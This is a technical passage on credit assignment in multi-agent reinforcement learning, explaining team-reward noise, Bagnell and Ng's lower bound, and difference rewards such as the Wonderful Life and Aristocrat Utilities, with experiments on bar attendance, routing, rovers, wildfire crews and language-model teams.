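The team reward is not hard to learn from when there are only two units. Suppose the firm adds 98 more units, each of which contributes 0 or 1 to G at random with equal odds, and suppose B has settled on format 0. A's choice of format still changes G by 4, because the two original units contribute 10 if A uses format 0 and 6 if it uses format 1. Each new unit's contribution has a variance of 1/4, so the total from all 98 has a variance of 24.5 and a standard deviation of about 5. In a single trial, this noise is usually as large as the effect A is trying to detect.

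A can reduce the noise by averaging. If it tries each format k times, the difference between its two averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

√(2 × 24.5 ÷ k) = 7 ÷ √k

To bring this down to 2, half the size of the effect, A needs 13 trials of each format, and it will still rank the formats wrongly about 2 percent of the time. With 998 extra units, the variance is 249.5 and A needs 125 trials of each. In general, A needs about m/8 trials of each format for m extra units, so the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of other agents.

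The same calculation shows how learnability affects learning time. The team reward's learnability for A is 0.81 with 98 extra units and 0.25 with 998. The number of trials needed of each format is 8 divided by the square of the learnability, so halving the learnability quadruples the learning time.

If the new units also have to learn which of two options adds 1 to G, each needs more trials than A. Its choice changes G by only 1, so it needs about 194 trials of each option to reach the same confidence. All the agents can experiment at once, so they can use the same trials.

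A computer program can easily run 13 trials of each format, but a department head who sees one result per quarter would need six and a half years to complete all 26. The calculation assumes that the units vary independently. If all 98 rose and fell together, as they might in a shared market, the standard deviation would be 49 and A would need about 1,200 trials of each format. In that case, ten times as many units would require a hundred times as many trials.

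### Bagnell and Ng's theorem

A better algorithm than averaging could learn from fewer trials, but Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved a lower bound on the number needed in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*.

In their problem, each of n agents chooses between two actions. One action is right and earns a local reward of 1, and the other earns 0. G is the average of these local rewards, so it equals 1 when every agent is right. The learning algorithm may control all the agents and remember every joint move, but it sees only G. To guarantee a result within ε of the best, for any fixed ε below 0.05, it needs at least this many trials:

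m ≥ (0.32n − log 4) ÷ log(n + 1)

The logarithms are natural ones. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm at the bottom, the bound is proportional to n.

The proof works by counting. G can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different reward sequences. If the algorithm involves no randomness, its final choice of actions depends only on the sequence of rewards it receives, so it has at most (n + 1)^m possible final choices.

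Suppose a coin flip decides which action is right for each agent. Any joint move fixed in advance gets about half the agents right, and its chance of getting at least 90 percent right is at most e^(−0.32n). The chance that any of the algorithm's possible final choices does so well is therefore at most (n + 1)^m × e^(−0.32n). If m is below the bound, this chance is less than 1/4, so the algorithm fails on more than three quarters of such problems. Bagnell and Ng extend the argument to algorithms that use randomness.

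There are n yes-or-no facts to learn, and one value of G carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits of information about them. Neither more computing power nor better coordination can remove this limit on information.

### The traffic lights

Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with a city that has 100,000 traffic lights and gets one trial per day. They write that an algorithm that learns only from the total traffic flow may need on the order of 100,000 days. But for n = 100,000, their formula gives about 32,000 ÷ 11.5, or roughly 2,800 days (under eight years). The larger figure leaves out the constant 0.32 and the division by the logarithm, which together reduce the estimate by a factor of 36.

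But 2,800 is only a lower bound, and more days may be needed. We can estimate how many would be enough from an old puzzle about finding counterfeit coins with an accurate scale, which has the same structure. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2020) reviews the known results. Identifying every counterfeit among n coins takes at least n/log₂(n + 1) weighings, and Erdős and Rényi showed that about 2n/log₂ n random weighings are very likely to suffice. For 100,000 lights, these formulas give about 6,000 and 12,000 days.

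Such methods need a central solver that has a record of what every light did each day. A light that learns separately has only its own actions and G to learn from. Suppose each light compares its average G under its two actions while all the others choose at random. The other lights' choices make G vary with a standard deviation of 158 lights, while the light's own action changes G by only one light. It would take about 270,000 days for 95 percent of the lights to identify their right action.

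| How the lights learn | Days for 100,000 lights |
|---|---|
| Any method that sees only G (Bagnell and Ng's lower bound) | at least 2,800 |
| Central solver, random settings, every light right | about 12,000 |
| Changing one light at a time, every light right | about 100,000 |
| Each light compares its own averages, 95 percent right | about 270,000 |
| Each light sees its own local reward | 1 |

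So 100,000 days is about right for a simple procedure, though the theorem doesn't establish it. The last row is so low because a single reward of 0 is enough to show that a light's other action is the right one.

### Learning with local rewards

When results are noisy, one trial is no longer enough even with local rewards, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, n. Suppose the right action earns 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. After k trials of each action, the chance that a given agent ranks them wrongly is at most e^(−0.36k), and the chance that at least one of the n agents does so is at most n times that. So 25 trials of each action give 400 agents at least a 95 percent chance of all being right, and 41 trials are enough for 100,000 agents.

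Bagnell and Ng prove a similar result for agents that affect one another over time. Each agent has a state, such as the length of the queue at a traffic light, which depends on the states of a limited number of neighbours. The agents first explore. The algorithm then uses all their local observations to estimate how the system works, and computes a good policy for the whole system from these estimates. The number of trials it needs grows with log n, provided exploration reaches every local situation often enough. Finding the policy can still take a great deal of computation.

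Bagnell and Ng's theorems show how much learning slows when the learner cannot see the agents' separate results. They give no reason to prefer a local reward that conflicts with G. The lower-bound problem has no coupling, so local rewards there are both factored and learnable, and the designer has no trade-off to make. In the version with neighbours, the algorithm uses local rewards as data but still maximizes G.

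*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) later introduced a method in which the agents themselves need only local information. Here, too, agents directly affect only their neighbours, and their influence fades exponentially with distance. The algorithm can therefore ignore everything more than κ links from an agent. The resulting error shrinks exponentially as κ grows, and the complexity depends on the size of the largest κ-link neighbourhood instead of the whole network.

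The enlarged firm is an extreme case. A affects only B, so A's reward could be the earnings of A and B plus the gain from matching. This reward is still factored, but it omits the other 98 units and their noise.

### Bagnell and Ng's simulations

Bagnell and Ng tested the noisy problem above with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The paper's text gives the number of agents as 400, but the graph's title gives it as 200. One learner received every local reward. The other received only G and used least squares, a standard fitting method, to estimate how much each agent's action contributed. The learner with local rewards needed fewer trials. This is unsurprising because a least-squares fit with one unknown per agent needs about as many trials as agents before it has a unique answer. A gradient-based method that used only G did considerably worse than either.

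The other test used a ring of computers that failed at random, and more often when a neighbour had failed. The agents decided which machines to reboot, and G rose with the number of machines running. Both groups used REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. One group received G, while each agent in the other received only the rewards from its own neighbourhood.

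The number of trials needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents with G, but stayed essentially the same with neighbourhood rewards, up to more than 100 agents. In this experiment the local rewards could conflict with G, since a failure can spread beyond the neighbourhood, and Bagnell and Ng note that the local version is not guaranteed to reach the best joint policy. The experiment is therefore closer to the real trade-off than the theorem is, but they emphasize the difference in speed.

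### Noise in policy gradients

REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method. Many current systems use methods of this kind, including language models trained by reinforcement learning. An agent's policy is a set of adjustable probabilities for its actions. After each batch of trials, the agent uses its rewards to estimate how to change those probabilities to raise the expected reward, then adjusts them in that direction. With a team reward, the estimated direction is right on average for G, but each estimate includes noise from what the other agents happened to do.

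Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much noise the others can add. They compared an agent that learns from the value of the whole joint move with one that learns from the value of its own action, averaged over what the others might do. For a problem with a single step, the difference in variance is at most

(n − 1) × ε² × B²

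Here ε is the most that any one agent's action can move the expected reward from that agent's average, and B limits how strongly the agent's probabilities respond to its parameters. In the firm, each of the 98 extra units moves G 1/2 above or below its average. Their squared effects sum to 98 × 1/4 = 24.5, the same variance as before.

This is an upper bound, so linear growth is possible but not proven. Kuba and colleagues also showed that subtracting the expected reward over the agent's possible actions, given the others' actions, removes n from the bound. The noise from the agent's own exploration remains, and they assumed that the agents know these expected rewards exactly.

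Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how the variance of the shared-reward gradient estimate grows with the number of agents. They used a game simple enough to calculate the true gradient. Each agent places one unit of demand on one of several resources, and all agents share a penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. It grew slightly faster than in proportion to the number of agents, rising 640-fold while the number of agents rose 300-fold.

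### From noise to slower training

A noisier gradient does not necessarily slow training by the same factor. Yang and Liu also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers. They compared two standard methods, MAPPO and IPPO, with their own, which adds guidance from a mathematical model of the system. With two agents, all three did about equally well. With ten, the standard methods scored about −29 and the guided agents −9.7 (closer to zero is better), even though the standard methods had trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. The gap widened with the number of agents, as we would expect if noise were the cause. But the guided agents also had knowledge the others lacked, so noise may explain only part of the gap.

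Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) isolated the effect of noise more cleanly in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Several copies of a small language model each answer a mathematics problem, a router picks one answer, and the team earns a reward of 1 if that answer is correct. Ben-Gal and Tong compared this team reward with signals that estimate each agent's contribution. With three agents, they found no reliable difference. Over seven runs, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the team reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points with two contribution signals.

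The experiments then used teams of nine. Before training, the noise in a contribution signal was 41 percent of the team reward's noise with three agents, 15 percent with six and 9 percent with nine. In the main test, the router picked answers uniformly at random, so the signals produced the same average update and differed only in noise. Identical copies within a team learned from the same answers and results, but with different signals.

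The copy with the contribution signal beat the copy with the team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also tolerated larger learning steps. At the largest step size in this main test, 4 of 10 copies with the team reward ended more than 5 points below their starting accuracy, compared with none of those with the contribution signal. With each signal at its best step size, the average gain was 8.3 points with the contribution signal and 2.8 points with the team reward. The size of this advantage is very uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 20 points), but the experiment is good evidence that noise alone can slow learning.

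A random router also slows learning more than the calculation for the firm suggests. Each agent's answer counts in only one of every n trials on average, so its effect on the expected reward shrinks by a factor of n, while the variance of the reward stays about the same. The number of trials needed to detect the effect therefore grows with the square of n.

Results from Deshmukh and colleagues show that the link between noise and performance can be weak. In their simulated teams of 16 agents acting in sequence, estimating each agent's credit from the team reward gave 30 times the mean squared error of their own method. Yet when they trained teams of different sizes with the team reward, regret (a measure of reward lost during learning) rose only from 0.116 with two agents to 0.125 with ten. Their own method had slightly higher regret with two agents, at 0.125, and lower regret with ten, at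 0.102.

One likely reason is that a learner taking many small steps averages out much of the noise. That would fit Ben-Gal and Tong's finding that the team reward did worst when the steps were large. Agents may also be able to avoid much of the noise by recovering individual signals from the shared result. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, does this by replaying a run with one message changed.

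### Faster growth under coupling

The linear rule assumes that the agents' effects on G add up. If the agents are strongly coupled, the number of trials needed can grow much faster. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe and colleagues (2017) consider N agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a shared reward of 1 only if all their choices match. They state that when every agent starts by choosing at random, the chance that one trial moves the policies in the right direction is proportional to 0.5^N.

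At that exact starting point, both actions are equally good and the true gradient is zero, so there is no right direction. But the difficulty is real once the agents begin to favor one action. Suppose every agent except A chooses 1 with probability 0.6, so that A should choose 1 too. When A chooses 1, it earns the reward about once in 99 trials in a team of ten, and about once in 16,400 in a team of twenty.

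By the standard used for the firm, where the effect has to be twice the standard error, A needs about 425 trials of each action in the team of ten and about 66,000 in the team of twenty, so doubling the team multiplies the trials by more than 150. A designer can't avoid this by rewarding agents for their own results, because no agent in this game has a result of its own.

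## What does rewarding marginal contribution achieve?

It keeps an agent's reward factored while removing much of the noise that the other agents add. An agent's marginal contribution is one kind of difference reward, which is G minus a term that the agent's own move cannot change:

D(a, b) = G(a, b) − h(b)

Here a is the agent's move, b stands for everyone else's moves, and h can be any function of b. If the agent switches from a to a′ while the others stay put, h cancels:

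D(a′, b) − D(a, b) = [G(a′, b) − h(b)] − [G(a, b) − h(b)] = G(a′, b) − G(a, b)

The reward and G therefore change by the same amount, so D is factored for every choice of h. For the same reason, D has the same equilibria as the team reward, including inferior ones such as (1,1) in the firm. The choice of h affects only how easily the agents learn. A good h rises and falls with G as the other agents change their moves, so subtracting it cancels most of the noise they create.

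### The Wonderful Life Utility

Wolpert and Tumer's first choice of h was the value G would have had if the agent had made some fixed move c:

WLU(a, b) = G(a, b) − G(c, b)

They called this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Replacing the agent's move with c is called clamping, and c is the clamping parameter. If c stands for absence, the reward is the agent's marginal contribution. But c can also be an ordinary move, or one that the agent could never make, as long as G can still be computed.

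Suppose the firm clamps A to format 0. A's reward is then 0 whenever it uses format 0, because its actual move and the clamped move are the same. If A uses format 1, its reward is 6 − 10 = −4 when B uses format 0 and 9 − 3 = 6 when B uses format 1.

In the enlarged firm, the 98 extra units add the same amount to both terms of A's marginal contribution, so they cancel. If B has settled on format 0, A's reward is 0 for one format and −4 for the other, so A needs only one trial of each to tell which is better. Under the team reward, A needed 13 trials of each, or 125 with 998 extra units.

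B still influences A's reward after clamping, and clamping can even increase that influence. At (1,1), if B switches its action, the team reward changes by 3, but A's clamped reward changes by 10, from 6 to −4. If A switches, each reward changes by 6. By Agogino and Tumer's ratio, A's learnability is therefore 6/3 = 2 with the team reward and 6/10 = 0.6 with the clamped reward.

The signal-to-noise measure gives a similar result for the original firm. When B chooses at random with equal odds, A's learnability is 0.28 with the clamped reward and 0.37 with the team reward. But each extra unit adds 1/4 to the variance of the team reward and doesn't change the variance of the clamped reward. With more than 21 extra units, the clamped reward is easier to learn from. With 98, A's learnability is still 0.28 with the clamped reward but falls to 0.18 with the team reward. So clamping helps most in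 large groups where each agent is coupled to only a few others.

### The Aristocrat Utility

The best h for learning turns out to be an average. Let f(a′) be the probability that the agent makes move a′, and let

Ḡ(b) = Σ f(a′) × G(a′, b)

Ḡ is what G would be on average if the agent drew its action again while the others kept theirs. Wolpert and Tumer called G − Ḡ the Aristocrat Utility. They explain that the name loosely reflects the comparison between the agent's actual action and its average one.

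To see why this choice maximizes learnability, assume that the other agents' moves do not depend on the agent's own move. Subtracting h then lowers the average reward from every move equally, so all difference rewards have the same signal. The best one is therefore the one with the least noise. For any h, the variance of the reward, averaged over the agent's moves, splits into two parts:

average variance of (G − Ḡ) + variance of (Ḡ − h)

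The designer cannot change the first part. The second is zero when h equals Ḡ, or differs from it only by a constant.

In practice the other agents are learning too, and they may respond to what the agent did earlier, so the assumption is only approximately true. Wolpert and colleagues say the result holds under "usually benign approximations".

The table compares A's rewards in the original firm. The Aristocrat Utility here gives A's two formats equal weight, and learnability is Agogino and Tumer's ratio.

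| A's format, B's format | Team reward (learnability) | A clamped to format 0 (learnability) | Aristocrat Utility (learnability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 10 (0.57) | 0 (infinite) | 2 (0.8) |
| (1,1) | 9 (2) | 6 (0.6) | 3 (1.2) |
| (1,0) | 6 (1.33) | −4 (0.4) | −2 (0.8) |
| (0,1) | 3 (0.86) | 0 (infinite) | −3 (1.2) |

The result that the Aristocrat Utility is the most learnable concerns the signal-to-noise measure, which averages over B's moves, and does not hold at every joint move. When B chooses at random, the Aristocrat Utility scores 0.4 on this measure, which equals the ceiling derived earlier for difference rewards in this firm.

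Aristocrat Utility is hard to compute because the designer needs the value of G for every move the agent might have made, as well as the agent's move probabilities, which change as soon as the agent starts learning from the reward. As an agent settles on a move, its Aristocrat Utility approaches a Wonderful Life Utility clamped to that move. For example, if A comes to use format 0 nine times in ten, its Aristocrat Utility is 0.4 or −0.6 for format 0 and −3.6 or 5.4 for format 1, depending on B. These values are close to those of the reward clamped to format 0.

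Outdated probabilities make the reward noisier than necessary, but it stays factored because the subtracted term still does not depend on the agent's current move. Wolpert and Tumer therefore used two shortcuts. They assumed that the agent makes all its moves equally often, and they clamped it to its average move instead of averaging G over its moves. The firm could not use the second shortcut, because it has no format halfway between 0 and 1, but in the bar problem a formula can easily add one seventh of a visitor to each night.

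### Three ways to clamp a bar visitor

In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer compared three clamping choices on the bar problem. Every week, each of 60 agents picks one of seven attendance patterns. In the simplest version a pattern covers one night, and in five harder versions it covers two to six nights. If x agents attend on a night, that night adds x·exp(−x/c) to G, an amount that is highest when x equals c. Wolpert and Tumer raised c from 3 to 15 across the versions to keep the crowding roughly constant.

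The learners were much like the simple ones described earlier, and each kept one running estimate per pattern. A temperature setting controlled how random their choices were. Before learning began, all agents chose completely at random for a while to collect data.

Write φ(x) for what a night with x visitors adds to G. When agents attend one night each, the three clamps give these rewards:

- Staying at home: the agent gets φ(x) − φ(x − 1) for its own night, which is the difference its visit made there. It only needs to know that night's attendance.
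- Attending every night: the agent's own night cancels out, because the agent is there in both cases. Its reward consists of φ(x) − φ(x + 1) summed over the other six nights, so it depends on the attendance on all of them.
- The average pattern: the clamp puts one seventh of a visitor on each night. The other six nights still affect the reward, but only slightly, and computing it requires the attendance on all seven.

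The theory predicts that the average clamp should do best, and that the other two clamps should do better the closer they are to it. The results, averaged over 20 runs, fit this prediction well. The average clamp did well in all six versions. Clamping to every night did poorly when agents attended only a few nights, but matched the average clamp when they attended six of the seven. As the number of nights rose, clamping to staying at home became slightly worse and the team reward became much worse. The team reward performed poorly throughout because of its high noise.

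Temperature mattered least with the average clamp, which worked well until agents were choosing almost at random. Clamping to staying at home worked over a narrower range. With the team reward or the clamp to every night, performance was lower and good temperatures were harder to find. The main comparison used the best temperature for each reward, which was about ten times higher for the team reward than for the others. A poorly chosen temperature therefore does not explain the team reward's poor results.

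A test with music formats supports the same rule. Wolpert and colleagues had 100 agents each choose three of four formats, with G as the agents' total satisfaction. Clamping an agent to no formats gives its marginal contribution, as in the Groves mechanism of economics, but clamping it to all four worked far better. Agents always use three formats, so all four is closer to their average choice than none is. Removing the agent is the most intuitive baseline, but it can be a poor one for learning.

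### Speed and group size in the bar problem

In their earlier bar simulations, with 168 agents and an ideal attendance of six, Wolpert and colleagues also measured how much faster agents learn from a difference reward. The clamped move was staying at home. They used the same learning settings for every reward and averaged the results over 50 runs.

When only one night counted towards G, agents with the team reward took 1,250 weeks to reach the best result, five times as long as agents with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, agents with the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues estimated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward.

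With seven equal nights, there are too many agents for every night to be pleasant. The best arrangement is to have six agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Agents with the difference reward found this arrangement in a typical run, as the table shows for week 2,000.

| Private reward | Typical attendance | Average G per week |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | six agents on each of six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 |
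| Team reward | between the two extremes in quality | 6.01 |
| Equal share of the night's value | spread evenly over the week | 3.25 |

Under the difference reward, the crowd stays where it is. An agent among the 132 has almost no effect on its night's value, which is already near zero, so its reward is practically zero. If it moved to a night with six visitors, it would lower that night's value and receive about −0.03. With equal shares, it would receive about 0.31 on that night, so it would move, and agents would keep moving until every night was overcrowded.

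The researchers also varied the number of agents in the version where one night counted. After 2,000 weeks, small groups did well with the team reward, but performance fell as groups got larger. Group size had little effect with the difference reward. Equal shares gave poor results at every size.

*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) later found the same ordering with a different learning method. Its 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each best with seven visitors, and could move only to a neighbouring section. The difference reward did significantly better than the team reward, which did significantly better than a local reward based on the agent's own section.

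They then added a bonus that steered each agent towards a section chosen in advance. Agents with the difference reward and this bonus converged 23.8 times faster than agents with the difference reward alone. The assigned sections nearly solved the problem, so much of this speed came from the designer's prior knowledge. Still, the result means that there are other ways to speed up learning besides removing other agents' noise, and that removing this noise is not always enough.

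The early experiments do not show how a difference reward compares with stronger methods. The learners kept little more than one average per action, and the main comparison was with the plain team reward, which is weakest in large groups. The bar problem also suits difference rewards unusually well. Agents affect each other only through attendance, so clamping a visitor to staying at home removes the noise from every night except the one it chose.

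### When other agents react

So far, changing one agent's move has left the others' moves unchanged. If the others act later and can respond, clamping only that agent may give a reward that is not factored. Suppose B sees A's format and always copies it, so the firm earns 10 if A uses format 0 and 9 if A uses format 1. A's reward is the firm's earnings minus what the firm would earn with A clamped to format 0 and B's move unchanged. A therefore gets 10 − 10 = 0 for format 0 and 9 − 3 = 6 for format 1. The 3 is what the firm would earn if A used format 0 and B used format 1, but B uses format 1 only when A does. A will learn to use format 1, and the firm will earn 9 instead of 10.

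One solution is to work out what B would have done. If A had used format 0, B would have copied it and the firm would have earned 10, so A should get 9 − 10 = −1 for format 1. Wolpert and Tumer avoid this prediction by clamping everything that the agent's move affects, which they call its effect set. Here they would clamp both A and B to format 0, so the subtracted term would always be 10. Their method needs only G, a record of what happened, and a list of what the agent can affect. The clamped history does not have to be one that could have occurred.

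But a larger effect set usually cancels less noise. If the set included every other agent, the subtracted term would be a constant and the reward would be as noisy as the team reward. In *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, Tumer and Wolpert (1999) sometimes left agents that were only slightly affected out of the set, accepting a small loss of factoredness to make the reward easier to learn.

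They used such a reward to route data through networks that show Braess' paradox, in which adding a link makes traffic slower for everyone. In a road example, six drivers travelling between two towns each have a travel cost of 83 units, which rises to 92 after a new road opens because each driver picks the lowest-cost route without regard to the others. In a simulated network of the same shape with three units of traffic, a new link raised the average cost from 66.5 to 73.0 when each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic. With the difference reward, the link lowered the average cost from 66.7 to 64.5. Across the four networks tested, costs were up to 32 percent higher with lowest-cost-path routing than with the difference reward. However, an algorithm with full knowledge of the network made about half of the learning routers' decisions. Without that algorithm, the learning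 routers only matched lowest-cost-path routing in the network above and did worse in a larger one. In Wolpert and colleagues' earlier packet-routing tests, learning routers closed about 36 percent of the gap between lowest-cost-path routing and the optimum, but they followed the lowest-cost path part of the time.

Deshmukh and colleagues adapted the Aristocrat Utility to agents that act one after another. They reward each agent with G minus the average G expected given what earlier agents have done. This average covers the agent's possible moves and the later agents' likely responses to each. If A chooses first, picking either format with equal probability, and B copies A's choice, the average is 9.5. A therefore gets 0.5 for format 0 and −0.5 for format 1, which ranks the formats correctly.

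### Computing what would have happened

Every difference reward based on clamping needs the value of G in a situation that did not occur. In the bar problem, finding this value takes almost no computation, because G is a simple formula and attendance is known. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues point out that finding it is often difficult in other problems, because the agents may not know the formula for G or be able to observe the whole system. They used a local estimate of G instead. In a simulated congestion problem, agents that knew only their own state and action and the announced value of G estimated their difference rewards well enough to perform about as well as agents with exact ones.

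A designer with a simulator can replay a situation with one agent's move changed. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tests this on a simulated fire fought by four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. After each step, the simulator repeats the step once for every agent, leaving out that agent's firefighting. Each agent's reward is the amount of burning its firefighting prevented.

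The fire spreads partly at random, so a replay must use the same random events as the original step. Otherwise the difference between the two includes luck as well as the agent's contribution. In a test on 32 saved moments, using new random events made the variance of the reward 934 times larger. Almost half of the calculated contributions were then negative, even though suppression in this simulator can never increase burning.

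Moghaddasi trained the agents with MAPPO, one of the standard methods that Yang and Liu used, and changed only the reward. The local reward counted the cells that an agent treated on or beside the fire. The table gives burn scores for eight training runs tested on 30 new fires. The burn score measures how long cells burned on average, so lower is better. The stricter water rules made ground crews carry and refill their water, and the looser fireline rules let them start a line from burned ground.

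| Private reward | Burn score under the main rules | With stricter water and looser fireline rules |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The difference reward beat the other two rewards in all eight matched pairs of runs under either set of rules. This is stronger evidence than the bar experiments gave, because the learners were modern neural networks and one of the other rewards was a local reward that worked better than the team reward. A difference reward estimated by a trained neural network did no better than the team reward, so the accuracy of the estimate matters.

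Even the replayed reward is an approximation, because it covers only one step. An agent that clears a strip of ground gets no credit if the strip stops the fire several steps later. In one fire that Moghaddasi examined, the trained ground crews favoured putting water directly on the flames, which has an immediate effect. Replaying more steps would capture delayed effects but take more computation.

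The choice of baseline also affects how much computation is needed. With eight agents, leaving out one agent's action at a time takes eight replays per step. An exact Aristocrat Utility would need the result of every alternative action. Each agent has 20 actions, so this would take 8 × 19 = 152 replays per step.

Moghaddasi also reviews two methods that change the imagined situation. In the first, called CLEAN, every agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best and explores only by calculating what G would have been if it had acted differently. This avoids the noise that teammates' exploration would add, but the agents need a formula for G. The other method, D++, addresses tasks that succeed only when several agents act together. If a fire needs three drones and two are there, removing one changes nothing, so neither drone learns that it was in a useful place. D++ adds imaginary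 copies of the agent and measures how much they would improve the result. The added term depends on where the agent is, so the proof that difference rewards are factored no longer applies.

### Fitted models and teams of language models

When replays are impractical, a designer can fit a model of G to past results and use it to estimate what would have happened. Deshmukh and colleagues' method, COSAC, fits the model with a single regression. In its simplest form, the model assigns a value to each agent's action and adds up the values. COSAC then simulates how later agents would have responded to other actions, without evaluating the real reward again.

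An additive model, which sums a separate value for each unit's choice, cannot represent how the effect of one unit's choice depends on the other's. If both units in the firm choose at random, A's average reward is higher by 1 with format 1, so the model values format 1 at 1 more than format 0 whatever B does. The resulting reward is infinitely learnable, but it is wrong whenever B uses format 0. The approximation has replaced a factored reward with one that ranks A's formats exactly as A's own earnings do.

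Deshmukh and colleagues tested this problem with a game in which two agents choose among four actions. The agents earn 1 if their choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. With the additive model, COSAC's regret was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 with the team reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced the regret to 0.084. Such terms solve the problem in a small team, but their number grows quickly as more agents interact.

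The method also gave promising but uneven results with language models. In one test, four small models answered science questions in turn. When the reward required them to agree on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with the team reward. When the reward depended on how many models answered correctly, the averages were 0.76 and 0.74. In a programming test, where a team planned, wrote, reviewed and finalized code, COSAC raised the average from 0.867 to 0.948, but one of the ten tasks produced 81 percent of this gain. COSAC did better than the team reward on four tasks, worse on four and the same on two.

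With a team of language models, a designer can also make a more direct comparison by removing one model and running the rest. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) bases each model's reward on how the joint result changes when that model is absent and the others stay fixed. This takes only a few extra evaluations per question, far fewer than comparing every possible subset of the team would.

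Even exact replays can do worse than the team reward if each one uses up a trial. Deshmukh and colleagues gave several methods the same number of reward evaluations in their simulated teams. Chen and colleagues' replay method had a regret of 0.244 with two agents and 0.273 with ten, more than twice that of the team reward. It used many of its evaluations on alternatives, which left fewer updates for learning.

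## When is a slightly misaligned reward better?

A reward that sometimes disagrees with G can be better if it is much easier to learn from and the disagreements do little harm. How much harm they do depends on the task and on how much the agents have already learned. Agogino and Tumer tested this on simulated rovers in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (2005) and returned to it in their 2008 paper.

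### The rover experiment

Thirty rovers start near the middle of a 100-by-115-unit plane and try to observe points of interest. An episode lasts 15 steps. Each point adds to G its value divided by the squared distance to the nearest rover, with distances below 5 counting as 5. A second rover beside the same point therefore adds nothing.

A rover senses how much value the points offer and how close other rovers are in each of four directions. A small neural network turns these eight readings into a move, and the simulation adds ten percent noise. The rover learns by altering its network and running an episode, and it tends to keep the alterations that bring more reward. The other 29 rovers are altering their networks too, so a good alteration can coincide with a bad episode for the group.

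Agogino and Tumer compared the team reward with three others:

- The local reward is what G would be if the rover were alone.
- The exact difference reward subtracts from G what it would be without the rover, which requires the position of every rover.
- The partial difference reward uses the same calculation but ignores distant rovers.

The rovers trained for 200 episodes with each reward, and the experiment was repeated 30 times. In the fixed environment, 15 points worth 3 each lay on the left and one point worth 10 lay on the right. Rovers with the local reward improved quickly and then levelled off. Rovers with the team reward improved slowly but overtook them. The partial difference reward beat the exact one, even though it is less factored.

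The local reward levels off because it encourages rovers to crowd together. If all 30 gathered at the valuable point, each would receive 10/25 = 0.4 from it, but G would include that 0.4 only once. Only distant rovers would observe the points on the left, which could add up to 1.8.

The partial difference reward removes noise, because the movements of distant rovers no longer affect it. Its errors are small, since an observation loses value with the square of the distance. Suppose a point worth 3 is 30 units from one rover and 20 units from another, which the first rover's partial reward leaves out. The first rover adds nothing to G for this point, but its reward still includes 3/900, or about 0.003, compared with 0.12 for a point right beside it.

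In the changing environment, every episode had a new random layout of 100 equally valuable points. The local reward made performance fall during training, and the exact difference reward performed best.

The local reward gives a rover no reason to use the sensors that detect other rovers. It learns to head for the richest cluster of points, and the rovers crowd together more as all 30 get better at this. A rover in the fixed environment could at least learn a route suited to that layout, but in the changing environment it needs a general rule, and a rule that ignores the other rovers tends to send them all to the same places.

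The new layouts also add noise to every reward, which probably explains why the exact difference reward overtook the partial one. Suppose other rovers add noise of 2 to a reward, and ignoring the distant ones cuts this to 1. If nothing else varies, learnability doubles. If the layout adds independent noise of 4, total noise falls only from about 4.5 to 4.1, and learnability rises by 8 percent. The partial reward would then be only slightly more learnable, and still less factored.

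Agogino and Tumer also mapped factoredness and learnability across the rovers' sensor readings before any training. In part of the map, the local reward conflicted with G more often than it would have by chance. The partial difference reward was much more factored than the local one and more learnable than the exact one. The team reward was generally hard to learn from, except near the points. They sampled rovers moving at random, which can mislead, but report that samples taken during learning looked much the same. In the changing environment, this method identified a good reward about 100 times faster than full simulations did.

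The comparison is harder to interpret because the last step in the 2005 paper's derivation of the exact difference reward leaves out the subtracted term. A reward without that term would give a rover full credit for getting slightly closer to a point than its neighbour, so it would not be factored. If the simulations used that version, the "exact" reward was misaligned too.

The experiment shows that a less factored reward can outperform a more factored one, and that changing the environment can reverse the result. The 30 repetitions reduce the role of chance, but they all use the same kind of task, so they cannot show how often this happens in other tasks, such as running departments in a changing market. The length of training also matters, because a designer who stopped early in the fixed environment would have preferred the local reward to the team reward.

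### Mixing the two rewards

A designer can also blend the local and team rewards. Suppose each unit in the original two-unit firm receives

(1 − w) × own earnings + w × G

where w is the weight on the firm's result. If B uses format 0, A gets 2 + 8w with format 0 and 3 + 3w with format 1, so A prefers format 0 once w exceeds 0.2. If B uses format 1, A prefers format 1 at any weight. For B, the corresponding threshold is 0.4.

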